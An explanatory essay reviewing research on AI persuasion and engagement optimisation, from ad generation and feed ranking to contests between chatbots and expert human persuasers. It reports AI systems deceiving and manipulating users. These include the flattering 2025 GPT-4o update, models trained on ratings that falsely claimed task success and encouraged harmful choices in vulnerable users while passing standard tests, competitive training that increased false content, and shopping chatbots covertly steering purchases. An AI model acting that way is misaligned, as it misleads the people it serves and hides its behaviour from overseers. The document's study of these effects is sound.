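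Some of AdLlama's gain in clicks may have come from Facebook having more ads to choose from, rather than from better writing. AdLlama's users created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Facebook favours whichever versions do best. The trial also compared two AI models with each other, not with human writers, and all the researchers are current or former Meta employees.

AdLlama is still an example of a company training a persuasion tool on the behaviour of millions of people. The model was small even for its time, with 7 billion parameters, and it learned from a single batch of old results. A larger model that kept learning from its own ads might do considerably better. But advertisers mostly want sales, and Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

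### How maximising attention can change beliefs

Ads and headlines compete for attention one at a time, whereas a social media feed chooses most of what its users see there. Suppose that 10% of the posts available to someone express hostility towards the other political party, and that these attract three times as many replies as other posts. A feed that allocated space in proportion to expected replies would fill this share of it with hostile posts:

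0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

Users now see two and a half times as much hostility as in an unranked feed, and may come to think that it is normal or deserved. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants users to dislike the other party and the software has no information about what they believe.

Smitha Milli and colleagues found this kind of amplification on Twitter, now called X, in an audit published in 2025. The platform's ranking algorithm showed people more posts that were emotional and hostile to the other side than a chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

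The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that software trained to maximise clicks over a long period could learn to make people's tastes more predictable, because that makes it easier to choose things they will click on. The software would have to learn from the long-term effects of its choices. A system that only predicts the next click is not rewarded for changing people's tastes, though it may change them anyway.

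### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

The largest experiments on feeds at first seemed to show that ranking hardly affects political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to change what consenting users saw for three months. In experiments with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one (*Science*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change detectably. In another experiment from the project, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for Facebook users, also without measurable effects on their attitudes or their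 belief in false claims.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study period. The ordinary feed, which Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one, may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect in an experiment on X, published in *Science* in November 2025. They used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds as they read, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they had a language model identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. For ten days, 1,256 participants saw either more or fewer of these posts. Each change altered how warmly people felt towards the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

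The difference in treatment probably explains why this experiment found an effect when Meta's did not. Duration cannot explain it, because this experiment was much shorter. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may offset each other, such as more untrustworthy content but less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect. Their result shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but not how much X's own algorithm does so.

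Germain Gauthier and colleagues studied that algorithm in a 2023 experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They did not become noticeably more hostile to the other party or change which party they supported. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their opinions.

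The difference seems to arise partly because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they stopped using the feed. This may help explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, where most participants had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it. Even if removing an algorithm makes little difference, the algorithm may already have changed people's minds.

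### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can also be trained on whether users like its answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had been trained partly in this way. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's own account, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

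An A/B test did not prevent the mistake, because the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Barnes had warned that training on simple customer feedback would lead to something close to this.

A chatbot can both please and persuade its users just by agreeing with them. In experiments from a 2025 preprint by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would have made the problem worse.

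*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested such training on a small model that had already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models and was repeatedly trained on their ratings. Within a few rounds, it learned several dishonest ways to win approval. When it failed to book a ticket, it claimed to have succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, it left out the disadvantages, and they became much more likely to go ahead.

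In conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the model for encouraging a harmful desire. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A company that checked only typical conversations might easily miss this. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

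These results show what training on approval can teach a model, but not how often this would happen with real people. The users were simulated, and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to spot by describing them as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers also conceded that the conversations about harmful choices were unrealistic.

A model trained on approval might reinforce what its users already think, an effect that ordinary persuasion experiments would miss. For example, half of a chatbot's users might rate a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70. If the chatbot encouraged each group in its view, the first group's rating might fall to 25 and the second's rise to 75. The average would still be 50, so an experiment that reported only the average would show no effect, even though the gap between the groups had grown from 40 points to 50.

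Chatbots also pick up persuasive habits from sources other than approval training. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in nearly every reply. But they counted appeals to logic as a persuasive technique, and they did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### Models that compete for an audience

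When companies or candidates use AI to compete for the same people, they are all under pressure to use whatever works. El and Zou (2025) studied this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then added a step to this A/B test by training the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

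The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's texts no better than the original model's. False content, as judged by GPT-4o, means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Texts with false content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
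| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Training increased false content in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Some of the errors were minor. In one post, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article reported at least 78.

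El and Zou interpret the results as a trade-off between competitive success and honesty. Two rows of the table don't fit this interpretation well. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more popular, which suggests training may cause some errors without any benefit to the seller. The election results fit this interpretation better, but the voters were simulated.

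The only test on humans involved Llama's sales pitches. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained model's text would make them more likely to buy the product, which is close to the result with the simulated audience. The test didn't measure actual purchases, but it suggests that a company could train a model on simulated customers and get some improvement with real ones. In a 2024 study that El and Zou cite, GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual results. If simulations can also rank messages that differ only slightly, which is harder, they would remove much of the cost of testing.

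### Gains in clicks and gains in conviction

Nearly all these improvements are small. If Meta could repeat AdLlama's 6.7% gain every year, click rates would take about 11 years to double, and later gains might be harder to find. However, changes can reach many people quickly. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o altered the behaviour of a product with around 500 million weekly users within days, and the company reversed it almost as fast.

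Clicks should also improve faster than convictions, because they are so much cheaper to measure. To detect a rise in the click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives:

16 × 0.032 × 0.968 / 0.002² ≈ 124,000 views of each version

A large platform gets these views in the course of its normal business. Now suppose a campaign wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points in stated support, the standard deviation among the 2020 presidential ads. If individual scores again have a standard deviation of 30 points, it needs:

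16 × 30² / 0.3² = 160,000 participants for each ad

At $2.50 each, they would cost $400,000 per ad. The campaign would still know only what people said right after watching, and it could never see how each of them voted because the ballot is secret.

Getting more clicks may do little to change minds. The petition experiments showed that success at one kind of influence can be almost unrelated to success at another. X's ranked feed increased engagement and changed opinions, but Facebook's users lost much of their interest in the chronological feed without any detectable change in their politics. So far, engagement optimisation has been much better at holding people's attention than at moving their opinions in a chosen direction. Chatbots could narrow that gap, because users tell them their opinions in conversation.

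## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them so?

The most demanding tests of AI persuasion compare language models with unusually persuasive people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other universities, ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the results of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, whom the researchers contacted again in September 2026 to see how much of the effect remained.

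### Contests with human persuaders

The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals before and after a text conversation. A program randomly paired participants with an AI model or a human, and the partner argued for an assigned side. A control group talked with an AI model about something unrelated to politics, so chatting with a machine could not by itself explain the results. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

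The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to professionals:

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Came from an online survey panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Won a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Had debated at world championships; held about five practice conversations | 6.0 |
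| Professional canvassers | 19 | Had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; received the topics a week ahead | 5.9 |

The experts had good reason to try hard because they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The debaters chose their issues and researched them beforehand.

The canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, several times the effect of a typical political ad. But AI moved people by about 12.8 points in the same experiment. It also won over 48% of the participants who initially opposed the side it argued for, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

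The researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than AI. People within each class differed little, with a standard deviation in their effects of only about 0.7 points after allowing for chance. This fits the suggestion that skill stops helping much beyond a modest level, at least for humans. The tournament winners were more persuasive than the random laypeople, but by a smaller margin than AI's lead over the winners.

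The humans' choice of tactics does not seem to explain why they lost. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones.

### Why AI won

The AI models had instructions to supply a lot of information, the strategy that worked best in 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 models and 76,977 participants. If better instructions alone explained the AI's lead, people should have been able to copy its approach. The second experiment tested this by giving 43 returning debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their earlier conversations to see how far each one had moved their partner and what AI would have written at any point. Coaching narrowed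 AI's lead to 4.1 points.

The AI still wrote longer messages than the coached debaters (294 words against 59) and replied faster (in under a second against 110 seconds). The researchers therefore made some of the AI models wait before replying and write shorter messages. These models wrote 55 words per message after an average wait of 92 seconds, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

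Persuasiveness may depend on claim density, the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Its partners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

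The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. Differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive these groups were, and claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. If claims explain AI's lead, humans and AIs that make the same number of claims should be equally persuasive. After adjusting for claims, the researchers found humans only 0.9 points behind AI, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

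This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because slowing the AI also changed its message length and claim density. The researchers also could not tell why more claims would persuade. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

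If claim density is the main cause, it offers diminishing returns. The number of claims rises about threefold from the slowed AI to the full-speed one, which is 1.6 doublings, and persuasion rises by 4.2 points:

4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

On this rough estimate, AI would need to make about 74 claims in a conversation to gain another 2.6 points. But six messages of 294 words each take around seven minutes to read, which is half the length of a typical conversation. A model that made twice as many claims would have to state them more briefly or keep people talking for longer.

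### Confident wording and tailored messages

An earlier contest pointed to a different explanation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for success, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised this to 78.0% when arguing for right answers and lowered it to 62.4% when arguing for wrong ones. Claude had a larger effect in both directions, raising it to 82.4% and lowering it to 55.1%.

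Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage to its greater use of words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". But DeepSeek v3, which they also tested, used such words even more than Claude did and had no significant overall lead over humans. In the later contests, AI used fewer of these words than the debaters and canvassers it beat. Confident wording may have helped Claude in the quiz, but it can't explain AI's advantage in general.

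AI's persuasiveness also doesn't seem to depend on finding the right message for each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message from a language model with messages tailored to the recipient and with exchanges designed to make people think through the issue. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Kokotajlo's imagined tool, which refines a sequence of moves on thousands of similar people, would involve much more elaborate tailoring than anything in these experiments. But so far, giving people a lot of information has made AI more persuasive than tailoring has.

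### People rarely notice false claims

A model that has to supply dozens of facts may run out of good ones. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models that gave the most information were both the most persuasive and the most prone to error. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The later contests support him, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. That is still a problem, because it means listeners barely penalised inaccuracy.

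After each conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". An automated system extracted the factual claims and checked them against the web. Participants' suspicion was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which suggests that they could not spot the errors. People also felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones.

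People did better in the quiz, where they often knew the answer. Some remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before this happened, but only 60.5% afterwards. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in the same way. People can therefore learn to discount an AI that misleads them, but only if they notice that it has. They are much less likely to notice when discussing an unfamiliar policy than when answering a trivia question.

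The accuracy of AI persuasion may thus depend mainly on the people who build and instruct the models. Some of the models in the contests were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Instructions alone may not ensure accuracy. In the experiments on real elections that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, the chatbots had instructions to stay factual, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made considerably more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, as Vargiu and Nai note.

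### How much remains after ten months

In September 2026, the researchers asked people from the three attitude experiments to rate the same proposals again. A total of 2,782 did so, typically ten months after the conversation. The table covers only conversations for which they had a new rating:

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
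| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The effect of human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero, while AI's was probably between 0.4 and 3.3 points. The effects of AI's arguments therefore lasted at least as well as those of humans' arguments, even though AI's partners had less time to think of objections. A difference that lasts for months is also hard to attribute to participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

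Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the 2025 experiments, about two fifths of the effect remained after one month. If it kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months, rather than 14%. The two sets of experiments used different models and topics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a small part of the change is fairly stable. A campaign would still gain much more from a conversation in the last week before an election than from one the previous winter.

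### Votes, petitions and donations

People's views on a policy they have seldom considered are easier to change than their preference between two famous politicians. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Vargiu and Nai put the average shift towards the chatbot's candidate at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. Voters had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, but had thought much less about psychedelics.

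Even the smaller effect is larger than that of most political ads. But participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and had agreed to listen. Outside an experiment, voters who suspect a campaign's chatbot of bias can close it.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their views. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that gave participants more information about an issue changed more attitudes but did not collect more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in their attitudes and at −0.15 with signing.

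A second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign raised the rate by 21.2 points, and a model free to choose among all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. A model can therefore get signatures from sympathisers without changing anyone's mind, which would explain why success at changing attitudes is unrelated to success at getting signatures.

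The fourth contest with professionals was over donations. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, competed with canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

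### Steering a purchase

A shopping assistant can influence a choice by praising some products and passing over others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would pick one of these about 20% of the time.

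| How participants chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Replacing a search engine with a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them increased it. The chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise did not predict whether people chose them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. These tactics are harder to notice than a sales pitch. Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6%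 of those who talked with the secretive one.

The choice mattered little to most participants, however. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, about two thirds took the dollar. The share was similar in every group, so the chatbot had not talked people into books they valued less than ones they would have chosen themselves. But people who would swap a book for a dollar have little reason to resist a recommendation, so the same chatbot might do much worse at selling a car. A real company could also promote products that suit the customer, whereas these books were chosen at random and often did not suit the participant.

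### What "superhuman persuasion" means

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The phrase has since become popular, and people use it rather loosely. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which cites the prediction, presents a program for a form of competitive student debate. In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used the heading "Superpersuasion" for his account of the contests with debaters and canvassers.

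In one sense, a system is superhuman if it beats the best humans at the same task, as chess programs do. AI beat every group of experts the researchers recruited for the contests, which suggests that by early 2026 it had reached this level in text conversations with strangers. The contests did not test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople, who might have done better.

Superhuman persuasion could also mean the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything. No AI in these experiments came close to that. After a conversation with AI, 52% of those who had opposed its side still did not support it. Chatbots moved Americans only 2 or 3 points between Harris and Trump. When Claude argued for the wrong answer in the quiz, people rejected it more than half the time, and many of those who accepted it would have been wrong anyway. The best AI persuader beats human persuaders on average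 but still usually fails to convert an opponent, because the outcome depends mostly on the listener.

The contests' conditions also favoured AI in some ways. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour for their attention. They prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign worker could have a file of facts ready. Human persuaders were also strangers to their partners, whereas much persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as friends or doctors and patients. The stakes were also low, since signing took little effort and a donation came out of a £1 bonus.

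Speech might remove part of AI's advantage. In the first experiment, the debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word message. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words per minute, they could have said around 240 words in that time, which is close to the length of AI's average message. AI could not talk much faster than that and still be understood. But it would still remember facts better than most people, so it could probably fit more of them into the same number of words.

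None of the contests tested what happens when someone talks to the same AI every day. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders but lost about a point of its lead with each further question, as people discovered that some of its advice was wrong. An assistant that was usually right would give its users fewer such reasons to doubt it.

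## Has the persuasive power of language models grown steadily or in jumps?

The contests with debaters and canvassers show how persuasive AI was in 2025 and 2026, but not how quickly it got there. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are more useful for this, because they compared 19 models by one method. The largest, xAI's Grok 3, took roughly 64,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. (Many people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different individuals.)

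The researchers compared models of different sizes and varied their instructions, the information they had about the listener, and their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but new post-training or better instructions could increase persuasiveness more in a single step.

### What size adds

The researchers gave a group of openly available models identical post-training to isolate the effect of size. In this group, each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training) added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Across all the models, it added 1.6 points. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, it added only 0.3 points, and the true figure could plausibly range from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9.

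An earlier experiment found less benefit from model size. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they were more likely to write coherently and stay on topic, and once a model can do that, extra size helps little. A conversation gives a model more ways to fail, such as misunderstanding an objection or having no answer to it. That may be why size still helped in the 2025 experiments.

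The 2025 result gives a rough annual rate. Suppose that the compute behind the leading models grows fivefold every year. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, the persuasive effect grows by:

1.59 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 1.1 points a year

The best models of early 2025 had an effect of about 10.6 points. At this rate, doubling that effect would take nearly ten years and more than 4 million times as much compute. The statistical uncertainty in the 1.59-point estimate allows for a rate of 0.7 to 1.5 points a year. If the estimate for the companies' own models is more accurate, the rate is only about 0.2 points a year.

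### What a change of method adds

OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treated the two as equal in size and different only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were both probably much larger. OpenAI's post-training methods are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible or whether the company knew about the effect.

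The table sets this gain beside others from the same experiments, and converts each into years of growth in compute at 1.1 points a year:

| Change | Gain (points) | Equivalent growth in compute (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 | 2.1 |
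| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, companies' models | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At the rates Barnes assumed in 2021, that many ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000, a small fraction of the $100 million she had in mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method improved the companies' models much less, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

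Hackenburg and colleagues reported that this help raised the effect of a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the researchers say that small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. This is slightly misleading, because fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference to their persuasiveness. The gain came from the reward model, itself a version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to run the whole system on a laptop would need a smaller reward model that worked as well.

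Researchers do not yet agree on which kind of training works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts from each stage. The first stage used conspiracy websites to stop the model refusing requests to persuade. The second used persuasive arguments and raised the model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The third taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments and added only 0.03.

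Imitation worked in this experiment and learning from comparisons did not, which is roughly the reverse of the 2025 result. However, the model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which is a weak starting point, so the second stage may mainly have taught it to write a proper argument. With about 167 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations from the final stage. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones, which is odd because a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the 2025 experiments. The texts or the test may have been unusually weak.

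Improvements in method are mostly one-off. A campaign that already tells its chatbot to use facts can't gain another 2.3 points from that instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of using every method together by predicting which of their conversations would be most persuasive and averaging the actual effects of the top 500. The average was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and it rose to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the AI. Adding the gains from instructions, reply selection and personal information to the newer GPT-4o's 11.8 points gives about 15, so the methods seem to combine fairly well. But an actor who already uses all of them has to wait for larger models or new methods to gain more.

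### The cost in accuracy

Several of these gains came with more false claims. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Instructing the newer version to supply facts lowered its share further, from 78% to 62%. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive conversations, AI made an average of 22.5 factual claims, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. In the average conversation, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

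The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make facts up, its accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable either. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations made the Llama models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. The trade-off arises when developers or campaigns push a model to produce more facts than it can get right. A company that measured only persuasion could therefore mistake a less reliable model for a better one.

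### Did late-2025 models make a leap?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports what looks like a jump. An earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla and others found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human persuasion. In the new paper, which covers models from 2025, AI was clearly more persuasive than campaign ads. The paper concludes that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

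Their direct evidence comes from an August 2025 experiment. They showed some Americans a 43-second ad in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 20.3 percentage points, and the ad raised it by 13.5.

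These figures count people who came to support the proposal, so they can't be compared with the points in the British experiments. Participants answered on a five-point scale, where each step equals 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, the effects are 14.2 points for AI and 10.4 for the ad, which makes AI's lead 37% instead of 50%. The chatbots also had more time than the ad, since a conversation could last up to 500 seconds.

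On the other issue, a higher minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the result for a similar ad from their earlier experiment. That ad had moved 9.7% of people, but they lowered the figure to 5.9% to allow for differences between the two samples. The chatbots moved 13.6%, which is 40% more than the ad if the original figure is right, or 130% more if the adjusted one is.

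In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared the ad with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. They tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, in a second study that November, but without an ad. They also changed the task. In August, every chatbot argued for the same side of an issue, whereas in November each one argued against whatever its partner believed.

Grok 4 took part in both studies and gives a rough way to compare them. On the minimum wage, its effect fell from 12.7% to 10.7% of people, presumably because the task had changed. If the other companies' models had really improved, their lead over Grok 4 should have grown:

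| Company | August model's lead over Grok 4 | November model's lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |

All three leads grew, by between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points, which is some evidence of progress from one set of models to the next. But the standard error of each increase is around 2.5 points, so none is clear by itself. OpenAI's figure also depends on the choice of measure, because GPT-4.1 was ahead of Grok 4 on the five-point scale. The results fit a moderate improvement better than a leap, and they can't rule out no improvement.

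The instructions given to a model mattered more than which company made it. Chen and colleagues told models to supply facts and evidence, an instruction taken from the British experiments. This made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5 moved 11.0% of people when told to use facts, compared with 20.4% when told only to persuade. Someone who had tested GPT-5 with the instructions that worked best on the previous generation would have concluded that OpenAI's models were hardly improving.

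### A trend that may come from the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 estimates of the difference. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so this average doesn't contradict later findings that AI was more persuasive than debaters and canvassers.

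The researchers also recalculated the average as they added the studies in order of date. AI was slightly less persuasive than humans in the early studies, but the average rose until the two were about equal as later studies were added. The researchers warn that this rise may reflect how people used the models rather than how good the models were, because the later studies relied more on conversation and personalisation.

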